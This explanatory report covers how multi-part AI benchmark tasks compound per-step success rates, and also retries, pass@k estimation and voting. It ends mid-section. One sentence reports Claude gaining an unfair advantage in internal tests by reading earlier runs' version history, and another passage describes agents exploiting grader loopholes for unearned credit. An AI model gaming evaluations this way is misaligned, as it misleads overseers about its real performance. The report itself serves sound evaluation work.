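# Pass rates of benchmark tasks that need several successes, and how many trials it takes to bound p

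## The question and the terms it needs

A benchmark for AI systems is a set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Many current benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that work through a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. These tasks often require several separate successes before the agent earns any credit, so an agent can do much of the work correctly and still score close to zero. Elementary probability is mostly enough to work out how close to zero the score will be and what an evaluator can infer from it.

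A hypothetical task, which this report calls the four-result task, requires four distinct valid results, such as four different bugs in a program, each with an input that triggers it. The agent makes one attempt at each result, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 if the judge accepts all four results and 0 otherwise, so the agent passes in 6.25% of runs.

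Now suppose an evaluator runs the task ten times. Each run fails with probability 0.9375, so all ten fail with probability 0.9375^10, or about 52%. An agent that cannot find a single bug also scores 0 of 10. The two agents then have identical rewards, even though over ten runs the first finds about 20 of a possible 40 valid results and the second finds none.

The task may also be at fault. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a leading model never passes a task over many runs, such as a hundred, the usual cause is a broken task or grader. Ten runs are too few to support even that diagnosis.

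### Terms

Usage varies in this field. Anthropic's guide calls a complete try at a task a "trial", while *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, calls it an "attempt". Some fixed notation therefore helps:

- A *sub-result* is one of the separate things a task requires, and *N* is the number of them. In the four-result task N = 4.
- An *attempt* is one try at one sub-result, and *p* is the probability that an attempt yields a valid sub-result.
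- A *run* is one complete try at the whole task.
- A *judge* is whatever decides if a sub-result counts. It may be a test program, another model or a person.
- A *binary reward* is a score of 1 for a run that meets every requirement and 0 for any other run, with no partial credit.
- *q* is the probability that a run passes, that is, earns the 1.
- A *trial* is one observation of success or failure in a statistical calculation. It can be an attempt or a run, depending on what the calculation is about.

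Attempts are *independent* if knowing that one succeeded does not change the probability that another does. When all N attempts are independent and share the same p, q equals p^N (the next section gives the derivation), so the 6.25% above is 0.5^4. Without independence, q can be much larger. If the agent got either all four results right or all four wrong, each with probability 0.5, p would still be 0.5 for every attempt, but q would be 50%.

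Real agents can fall between these cases. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which a team has to devise a communication protocol and then make a series of cuts, teams succeeded 79% of the time when the task needed one cut. If five cuts were independent and each had that success rate, teams would make all five 31% of the time. They did so 52% of the time, apparently because a team that makes its first cut can reuse the protocol for the rest. Each model played only nine episodes of each variant, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

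A *confidence interval* is a range computed from data by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions (95% unless the text gives another figure). For 0 passes in 10 runs, one common method gives an interval for q from 0 to about 31%. If many evaluators each did ten runs and used this method, at least 95% of them would get an interval that contains the true q. This does not mean that q has a 95% chance of lying between 0 and 31% in this case. That claim would require a view, held before the runs, of how likely the various values of q were.

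The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in the data. If the judge rejects valid work, the interval describes how often the judge passes runs, which is lower than how often the agent deserves to pass. The interval's width depends on the number of independent trials. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on long chains of requests to web services, and on some chains no model passed in any of its five runs. That is 95 failures, but runs of the same model are related, so they counted each model as one trial. Zero passes in 19 trials is compatible with a chance of up to 14.6% that a model passes at least once in five runs. Models built in similar ways are related too. Counting about seven separate training pipelines as the trials raises the limit to 34.8%.

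### Several results in one run, or several runs in a row

The same formula covers two situations that are easy to confuse.

One is the four-result task, where N things must go right in a single run. In the standard version, given in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a chain of reasoning has N steps, each step fails independently with probability ε, and the answer is correct only if every step is. The probability of a correct answer is then (1 − ε)^N, where 1 − ε corresponds to p.

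In the other situation, an agent must pass the same task in several runs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs of the same task pass. It was meant for customer service, where an agent gets the same request repeatedly and each customer expects it to be handled properly. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that passes 75% of runs and therefore passes three in a row about 42% of the time. Software testers knew this arithmetic long before. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) applies it to intermittent bugs, showing that a program that fails one run in ten will still pass five test runs in a row about 59% of the time.

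In this second situation, the pass rate of a whole run, q, is raised to the power of the number of runs. Both situations can apply at once. To pass the four-result task three times in a row, the agent needs all twelve attempts to succeed, which has a probability of 1 in 4,096.

Independence might also fail for different reasons within a run and between runs. Within a run, the agent carries its earlier work forward, so a method that worked once may work again, and an early misunderstanding may undermine all the later work. Separate runs start afresh only if the evaluator resets the environment. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous runs.

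Repeated runs can also show how consistently a model passes the same tasks, which a single pass rate hides. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each. The model Kimi-K3 passed 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% of them every time. For k = 20, the first figure estimates pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs passes, and the second estimates pass^k, the probability that all k pass. Pass@k measures what the model can do at its best, while pass^k measures whether a user can depend on it.

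### The case for all-or-nothing scoring

The best reason to require several successes is that partly correct work is sometimes worth nothing. Maloo (2026) defends this view in *KWBench* for professional tasks such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company. Each task has five mandatory criteria, and a response that fails any of them scores zero.

One of Maloo's examples is a performance plan for an engineer who has already sued a previous employer. A single goal that rests on colleagues' opinions is enough for the engineer's lawyer to challenge the plan, so averaging that failure with four successes would overstate how useful the plan is to the manager. He also found that models with a score of zero still met roughly half of the non-mandatory criteria. Without the mandatory check, they would have received substantial credit for polished answers to the wrong problem.

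Everyday tasks often require several things to succeed together. In *τ-bench*, the reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The shop's or airline's database must end in the right state, and the agent must have told the customer the required information. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests agents that build web applications, accepts an application only if every core function works in the version produced by a single run, so a working login page from one run can't be combined with a working checkout page from another.

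This argument is convincing for a legal document but much weaker for the four-result task, at least if the results are bug reports, because a programmer who receives three valid reports out of four has most of what she wanted.

Designers also worry that agents will earn partial credit without doing the work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office and desktop tasks, audited its scoring rules for such loopholes. For example, if a task requires the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the points along the way, an agent could earn credit for a driving route. Binary rewards do not remove this danger. Wan and colleagues grade each run pass or fail, and a reviewer trying to fool their grader still found six errors that made it score something other than the work.

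Partial scores may not be comparable across tasks. A 60 out of 100 on one task may represent much more progress than a 60 on another, because different people wrote the criteria. A full pass is easier to interpret. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a set of 97 scientific tasks, uses the share of fully completed tasks as its main, strict measure and treats the average score as descriptive only.

### What the binary reward discards

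The loss is easiest to see among failed runs. An agent that completes eight of ten subtasks gets the same zero as an agent that completes one, as *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) points out. When most runs fail, most of the data consists of these zeros. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, four of the models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Pass/fail scoring would have placed all four in that narrow range, however much the rest of their work differed.

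In training, a binary reward can discard nearly all the information in the scores. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a model that learns by comparing the rewards of six answers to the same question. Under a binary reward, only 21 of 6,000 answers earned anything, and answers that achieved up to 0.92 of the available rubric score got zero. When all six answers to a question get zero, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), in which agents design machine-learning algorithms, uses a continuous score partly to avoid this problem.

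Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. That seems right for diagnosis, but partial scores can hide differences in how often models complete tasks. On *OSWorld 2.0*, where tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores, 49.5% and 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%.

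Partial credit also does little to rank agents that already succeed. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) examines benchmarks on which the leading agents match or beat a reference solution, such as an expert's program. Partial credit for solutions that fall short of the reference generally did not help rank those agents, although on one benchmark, SWE-fficiency, it helped most.

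Many designers compromise between all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* awards weighted credit for each criterion, but a run scores zero if it fails an essential check, called a gate, and its score is capped (at 0.60, for example) if it fails a less important check, called a blocker. Other benchmarks publish both scores. *JoyFrontBench* ranks systems by full acceptance and uses partial scores to diagnose failures. The evaluator who saw 0 of 10 on the four-result task could have told the two agents apart by counting valid sub-results.

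### Three questions

The question is how to calculate the pass rate, q, when the chance that an attempt succeeds, p, is known. The calculation took one line for the four-result task because p was the same for every attempt, no attempt affected another, and the agent could not retry. Few real tasks meet all three conditions, and each departure from them changes the pass rate.

Both p and q depend on the agent and on the judge, which determines what counts as a success. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary digital work, 53.86% of runs passed when the pass mark was 75%. For the same runs, the pass rate fell to 31.72% with a pass mark of 85%, and to 7.38% with a pass mark of 95%.

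What can an evaluator infer about p from the observed passes? She doesn't know p in advance and has only a few rewards to work from, perhaps all of them zero.

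## Why the pass rate is p to the power N

In the four-result task, the first bug is valid in half of the runs, and in half of those, the second is also valid. Halving four times leaves the 6.25% of runs that pass.

Each halving uses the multiplication rule of probability: the chance that two things both happen is the chance of one times the chance of the other given that the first has happened. Write A1 for "attempt 1 yields a valid sub-result", A2 for the same about attempt 2, and so on, and let a vertical bar stand for "given that". For N attempts the rule becomes

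P(A1 and A2 and … and AN) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × … × P(AN | A1 and … and AN−1)

This equation holds for any events. Getting from it to q = p^N takes four assumptions.

The left-hand side is the chance that every attempt succeeds. It equals the pass rate q only if the task requires all N sub-results and a failed attempt is final. If any three valid bugs out of four were enough, the agent would pass 31.25% of its runs. If the agent could notice an invalid bug and replace it, q would also be higher, because some runs would pass despite a failed attempt.

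The other two assumptions simplify the right-hand side. If attempts are independent, P(A2 | A1) equals P(A2), and every later factor loses its condition in the same way. If all attempts also have the same chance of success, p, then the product of the N factors is p^N.

The formula holds whenever the agent succeeds with probability p at each step given that all earlier steps succeeded, even if the steps aren't independent. What the agent would do after a failure doesn't matter, because that run is already lost. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* uses the same reasoning to show that if every correct partial result leads to a correct next one with at least some fixed probability, that probability to the power N is a lower bound on the chance of completing the chain correctly. However, p is then the success rate when all earlier steps have succeeded, which may differ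 from the rate an evaluator gets by counting all attempts.

### Pass rates for different p and N

The table gives q for a range of values.

| p | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| 0.60 | 36.0% | 13.0% | 0.6% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| 0.70 | 49.0% | 24.0% | 2.8% | 0.08% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
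| 0.80 | 64.0% | 41.0% | 10.7% | 1.2% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| 0.90 | 81.0% | 65.6% | 34.9% | 12.2% | 0.5% | <0.01% |
| 0.95 | 90.3% | 81.5% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 98.0% | 96.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% | 36.6% |

An agent that gets 90% of individual results right passes a task with 20 parts in about one run out of eight, and a task with 100 parts in about one run out of 38,000.

Solving q = p^N for p gives p = q^(1/N), the success rate an agent needs on each attempt to reach a pass rate of q.

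| N | p for q = 10% | p for q = 50% | p for q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.707 | 0.949 |
| 4 | 0.562 | 0.841 | 0.974 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.933 | 0.990 |
| 20 | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.995 |
| 50 | 0.955 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

For long tasks it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the power into a multiplication: ln q = N ln p. When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so

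q ≈ e^(−N(1 − p))

The quantity N(1 − p) is the average number of failed attempts per run if the agent makes all N attempts. An agent that fails each part of a 100-part task 1% of the time averages one failure per run, and the approximation gives a pass rate of 36.8%, against an exact 36.6%. The approximation always overestimates the pass rate, and it gets worse as p falls. With 20 parts and p = 0.9, it gives 13.5% instead of 12.2%. For the four-result task, it gives 13.5% instead of 6.25%, which is too inaccurate to be useful.

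To pass 95% of runs on a task with 100 parts, an agent can fail each part at most 0.051% of the time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* derives the same limit for an agent that retries any step a checker rejects. The share of accepted steps that are wrong must stay below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N), where δ is the tolerated failure rate for the whole run. Dividing δ by N is simpler and gives a slightly stricter limit (5% over 100 steps is 0.05% each). This limit also works when steps are not independent, because the chance that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

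### How far an agent gets, and how much a small gain in p is worth

Instead of fixing the length of the task, one can ask how many steps an agent completes without a failure half of the time. Setting p^n = 0.5 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

The pass rate falls to 50% at about 7 steps for p = 0.9, 69 for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. For p near 1, this number of steps is roughly 0.693/(1 − p), so halving an agent's failure rate per step doubles it.

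The pass rate q = p^N is also very sensitive to p. Differentiating gives dq/q = N × dp/p, so a small relative change in p produces a relative change in q about N times as large. On a task with 20 parts, a 1% relative increase in p raises q by about 22%, slightly more than the predicted 20% because the increases compound. Compounding matters more for larger changes. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9, a relative gain of 12.5%, raises q from 1.2% to 12.2%. That is a factor of about 10.5, compared with the factor of 3.5 that the linear approximation gives.

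A large relative gain in the pass rate q can still be too small to observe. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 on the same task multiplies q by 38, but q stays below 0.01%.

### Scores that stay near zero and then jump

Five models, each larger than the last, might have a p of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on tasks with 20 parts. If an evaluator runs each model once on each of 100 such tasks, the two smallest will almost certainly pass none, and the middle one has a 92% chance of passing none. The fourth will pass about one task and the largest about twelve. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the largest model has an ability that the smaller ones lack, even though p rose by 0.1 from each model to the next.

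Researchers had reported many jumps of this kind. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of score had produced many of these jumps. It assumed that a model's chance of getting a single token (a word or piece of a word) right rises smoothly with the model's size, and that an answer counts only if all L of its tokens are right. Accuracy is then roughly that chance to the power L, which is the product rule with tokens as the sub-results.

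They tested this on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When a four- or five-digit answer had to match exactly, accuracy jumped at the largest sizes. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or changed to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that the smaller models did get some answers exactly right. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

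Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent and claim only that the approximation gives curves of the right shape. They also produced a jump on purpose by counting a set of images as correct only if the classifier got every image in it right. Under that rule, image classifiers that had improved smoothly with size seemed to gain an ability suddenly.

The product rule explains only part of their evidence. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. The product rule applies to exact match, but the multiple-choice grade needs only one right answer, so there are no probabilities to multiply. Its jump comes from a threshold, because the score goes from 0 to 1 when the model ranks the correct option above the others.

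Researchers still disagree about whether a smoother score always removes the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by pre-training loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better in training. On two sets of exam questions, models began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, whether they were scored by accuracy or by either of two continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still finds discontinuous behaviour with other measures. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

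For tasks with many steps, the multiplication of per-step success rates remains the more natural explanation for a sudden rise in scores. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step reasoning questions. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10^25 operations of training computation, then rose suddenly. In one set of questions, the last step is a simple division, which is unlikely to be an emergent ability, so the paper suggests that errors accumulating across the steps may have kept the earlier scores down.

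Under the formula, a smooth rise in p is enough to produce an abrupt rise in q. To find out whether p did rise smoothly in a particular case, an evaluator has to score the sub-results.

### When some steps are harder than others

If the steps have different success rates, q is their product, p1 × p2 × … × pN. Putting the average success rate into p^N gives an answer that is too high. For example, two steps with success rates m + d and m − d average m, but their product is m² − d², which is less than m² unless d is zero. In longer tasks, moving any two unequal rates closer together without changing their sum also raises the product, so for a given average the product is largest when all the rates are equal.

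Suppose three of the bugs in the four-result task are easy to find, with a success rate of 0.95 each, and the fourth is hard, at 0.35. The average success rate is 0.8, which predicts a pass rate of 0.8^4, or 41%. The true pass rate is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.35, or 30%. An evaluator who pooled all the attempts and reported p = 0.8 would expect about a third more passes than she gets.

The hard bug also limits q, which can never exceed the lowest of the success rates. Even if the agent always fixed all three easy bugs, it would pass only 35% of runs. Adding five percentage points to the success rate on the hard bug raises q from 30.0% to 34.3%, while the same increase on one easy bug raises it only to 31.6%. The gain is larger on the hard bug because raising a step's success rate from pi to pi + x multiplies q by 1 + x/pi, and pi is smaller for that bug.

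Runs can also fail because success rates decline gradually, not only because one step is very weak. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give the example of an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step, and becomes less reliable as the text it has to track grows. Using plausible rather than measured numbers, they have it fail on about 1% of transactions at the start, 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th. They give each step a log-loss of −ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the chance that step i succeeds, so that the losses can be added. Over the first 22 transactions the losses total 0.66, so the chance of getting all 22 right is e^(−0.66), or 52%. An agent that kept its initial failure rate would get through 77 transactions before its chance of having made no errors fell to half.

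### From missiles to language models

Engineers encountered the product rule during the Second World War. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten German V-1 missiles either exploded on the launching pad or came down too early, in the English Channel, although the builders had taken care to use good parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician who advised the project, worked out that the reliability of a system that needs all its components to function is the product of their reliabilities. Engineers now call this Lusser's law. The law requires the same assumptions as q = p^N, except that the components can differ in reliability. *Failure of Complex Equipment*, an early paper that took up a study of airborne radar, explores what happens when parts fail independently and one failed part stops the whole device.

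American engineers at first responded by demanding better components, and Høyland and Rausand report that this made systems more reliable. In a device with 100 parts, for example, raising each part's reliability from 99% to 99.9% raises the device's from 37% to 90%.

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, the computer scientist Yann LeCun applied the same formula to language models. He let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has a 0.7% chance. He concluded that models that write one token after another are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto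 regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

LeCun's argument depends on errors being permanent. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a model which reasons in writing can make a wrong estimate, notice it and still reach the right answer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, more carefully accepts the algebra but treats it as an open question whether the errors of trained systems, particularly those that use a checker, are independent and impossible to recover from. This seems to be the right way to frame the dispute. A wrong digit in the working often doesn't make the final answer wrong, so e has to be the rate of errors that do, which may be far lower than the rate of all mistakes. e may also vary over the length of an answer.

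*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) starts from the same formula and draws a much more hopeful conclusion. An agent with a p of 0.5 completes one step half of the time. To complete two, four, eight or sixteen steps half of the time, it needs a p of 0.707, 0.841, 0.917 or 0.958, respectively. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in p than the one before. Progress on short tests can therefore appear to slow while the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps growing exponentially.

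They then measured how far models get on a task so simple that neither missing knowledge nor bad planning could explain a failure. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn it got one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

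With a constant p of 0.99, a model's pass rate would have taken about 69 turns to fall to half. Falling to half by turn 15 implies an average p of at most about 0.955, so the success rate on the first turn was a poor guide to the rest. The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did on turn 100, which breaks the assumption of independence discussed in a later section. Earlier errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reason before answering.

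In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not get past six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. They ran these larger models only 20 to 50 times each, so the figures are approximate.

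If the product rule holds here, GPT-5 made a fatal error about once in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about once in 1,900. A test of single steps would have scored them at 99.99% and 99.95%, too close to tell the models apart. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 rarely made mistakes or often corrected them, because only the final total counted. LeCun's formula is of little use for predicting results on a given task until someone has measured e.

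## How retries and attempt budgets change the pass rate

The formula p^N applies when a failed attempt is final. Many tasks allow more tries, and how much these help depends on the rules for using them. Suppose the agent in the four-result task can make 12 attempts instead of four, each still succeeding independently with probability 0.5. Its pass rate is then 17.6%, 58.6% or 92.7%, depending on the rules.

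### Three ways to spend 12 attempts

With *whole-run retries*, the agent makes three complete runs of four attempts each, and it passes if any of them passes. One run fails with probability 1 − p^4, and all three fail with probability (1 − p^4)^3. The pass rate is therefore

1 − (1 − p^4)^3 = 17.6%

A run that finds three bugs contributes nothing to the next one.

With *separate retries*, the task names four particular bugs, and the agent gets three tries at each. It fails all three tries at a given bug with probability (1 − p)^3, or 12.5%, so it finds that bug 87.5% of the time. It needs all four, which gives

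(1 − (1 − p)^3)^4 = 58.6%

This is still the product rule, but the chance of succeeding within three tries takes the place of p.

With *pooled attempts*, any four valid results out of the 12 attempts are enough. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Exactly i attempts succeed with probability C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), and the pass rate is the sum of these terms from i = 4 to i = 12. It is quicker to subtract the cases with too few successes. When p is 0.5, all 4,096 patterns of success and failure are equally likely, and 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 of them contain fewer than four successes. The pass rate is

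1 − 299/4,096 = 92.7%

The same figure applies to four named bugs if the agent can work on each until it succeeds and then carry the remaining attempts over to the next. The whole difference between 58.6% and 92.7% therefore comes from unused attempts. Under separate retries, an agent that finds each of three bugs on its first attempt still gets only three attempts at the fourth, and six attempts go unused.

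To pass at least 90% of the time, the agent needs 12 attempts if they are pooled, 24 if it retries each bug separately (six per bug), or 144 if each retry repeats the whole run. The gap is far wider for long tasks. If a task has 100 parts and p is 0.5, eleven attempts at each part give a pass rate of 95%, while an agent that could only restart the whole task would need about 2^100 runs on average to pass once. Each extra attempt per part halves the expected number of unsolved parts, so a task twice as long needs about one more attempt per part to keep the same pass rate.

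### When the agent misses its own failures

Retrying a single part helps only if the agent notices that the part failed. Suppose it misses a share m of its failures, and submits them as if they were valid, but never discards a valid result. It can then succeed on the second try only if the first one failed and it noticed. Let r = (1 − p)(1 − m) be the probability of a failure that it notices. The chance of ending up with a valid result within three tries is

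p + pr + pr² = p(1 − r³)/(1 − r)

With unlimited tries this becomes p/(1 − r). Raising each expression to the fourth power gives the pass rate under separate retries.

| Failures the agent misses | Pass rate, three tries per bug | Pass rate, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 46.6% | 68.3% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| 50% | 18.5% | 19.8% |
| 100% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

An agent that overlooks one in five of its failures does worse with unlimited tries than an agent that catches every failure does with three. The same table applies to failures that the agent can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, because these also end its tries at that part. Wrongly discarding a valid result is less harmful because it only uses up a try.

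Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this ceiling on programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They let models retry until a program passed a benchmark's basic tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the basic tests but were wrong. For some of these models, no number of retries could match the accuracy of a single program from GPT-4o.

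They also penalized wrong programs that were accepted. The best number of tries was then often below ten, even with no penalty for computation, and it could be zero for a weak model if the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a right one. Problems that take many tries tend to be hard, and accepted solutions to hard problems are more often wrong. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, so better tests would probably have helped more than a larger attempt budget.

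Correcting a longer piece of reasoning takes more than noticing a failure. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates three abilities: detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first wrong step, and producing a correct solution.

### When retries fail for the same reason

The formulas also assume that a new try has the same chance of success as the last. Suppose instead that the agent's method always works on half of all bugs and never works on the other half. An evaluator who gives it one try at each of many bugs will still measure p = 0.5. But retries don't help, so the agent passes 6.25% of runs however many tries it gets.

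Real agents probably fall between this case and full independence. For votes among repeated answers, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard correction that counts n attempts whose errors have an average correlation of ρ as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and the count never exceeds 3.3 however many attempts are added. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, found that taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points.

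### When repeated finds do not count

Pooled attempts reach 92.7% only if every valid result is new. A program may contain few bugs, and an agent that finds the same one twice has made no progress. Suppose the program has exactly four bugs and each successful attempt is equally likely to turn up any of them. The agent misses a particular bug in all 12 attempts with probability (1 − p/4)^12, or 20.1%. Adding this up for the four bugs counts some cases more than once, because the agent may miss several bugs. Correcting for the overlaps gives a pass rate of

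1 − 4(1 − p/4)^12 + 6(1 − 2p/4)^12 − 4(1 − 3p/4)^12 + (1 − p)^12 = 37.0%

For a pool of M bugs, the chance of finding exactly d different ones in n attempts is

C(M, d) × Σ (−1)^j × C(d, j) × (1 − p + p(d − j)/M)^n, summed over j from 0 to d

Subtracting the results for d = 0, 1, 2 and 3 from 1 gives a pass rate of 66.0% for six bugs and 80.9% for ten. It approaches 92.7% as the pool grows.

The last bug is the hardest to find, because once the agent has three of the four, only one attempt in eight yields the missing one. Finding all four takes 16.7 attempts on average, compared with eight if every valid result were new. If some bugs are easier to find than others, repeats become more common and the pass rate falls further. An agent avoids this problem if it keeps a list of the bugs it has found and can direct its search elsewhere.

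### Pass@k and its estimator

Whole-run retries are the situation that pass@k describes, so for independent runs it equals 1 − (1 − q)^k. To estimate it, an evaluator does n runs, of which c pass. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual estimator, for n of at least k:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no pass. Suppose one run out of five passed and the evaluator wants pass@3. Of the ten ways to choose three of the five runs, four leave out the run that passed. The estimate is 1 − 4/10, or 60%.

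The estimator is unbiased, meaning its expected value over repetitions of the n runs equals the true pass@k. All k runs in any given set fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so the expected fraction of sets in which every run fails is also (1 − q)^k.

Putting the observed pass rate c/n into 1 − (1 − q)^k instead gives an estimate that is too low on average, because it amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same failed run can count twice. In the example, this method gives 48.8%. For three runs of the four-result task, it averages 12.7% when the true pass@3 is 17.6%. The unbiased estimator averages 17.6%, but with n = k = 3 it can only return 0 or 1, so any single estimate is very imprecise. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for k up to 100.

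Those n runs must be complete, independent runs of the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who use the number of test cases for a single program as n. Tests of one program don't measure what another attempt would achieve.

Pass@k also assumes that somebody can pick out the run that passed. Chen and colleagues' model Codex-S solved 37.7% of their programming problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the benchmark's tests to choose a sample, but 44.5% when they chose the sample with the highest average probability per token, so most of the gain from the extra samples depended on having the tests.

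### Voting in place of a check

An agent that can't check its answers can repeat an attempt and take the most common answer. This works for numbers or game moves, where correct answers match, but not for the four-result task, because two valid bug reports may have nothing in common.

Voting succeeds only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If it isn't, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, as *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) proves for independent votes. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives an example in which each call to a model is right with probability 0.3 and abstains with probability 0.1. A vote over 16 calls is right 7.4% of the time if all the wrong calls give the same answer, and 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 answers. The chance that at least one of the 16 calls is right is the same in both cases.

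Models often share their wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Written reasoning may add to the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that it makes a model's errors less varied, although it also leaves fewer questions on which the reduced variety could change the vote.

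### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to complete a task on which p^N would be practically zero. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a run would contain about a thousand errors on average.

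One system for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle used separate language model calls for each move. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other before making the move, so outvoted errors never reached later steps.

The chance that the right answer wins has a simple form if all wrong votes go to a single alternative, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong votes throughout. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k, because it has k more wrong votes than right ones. This holds for every sequence, so the right answer wins with probability

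1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

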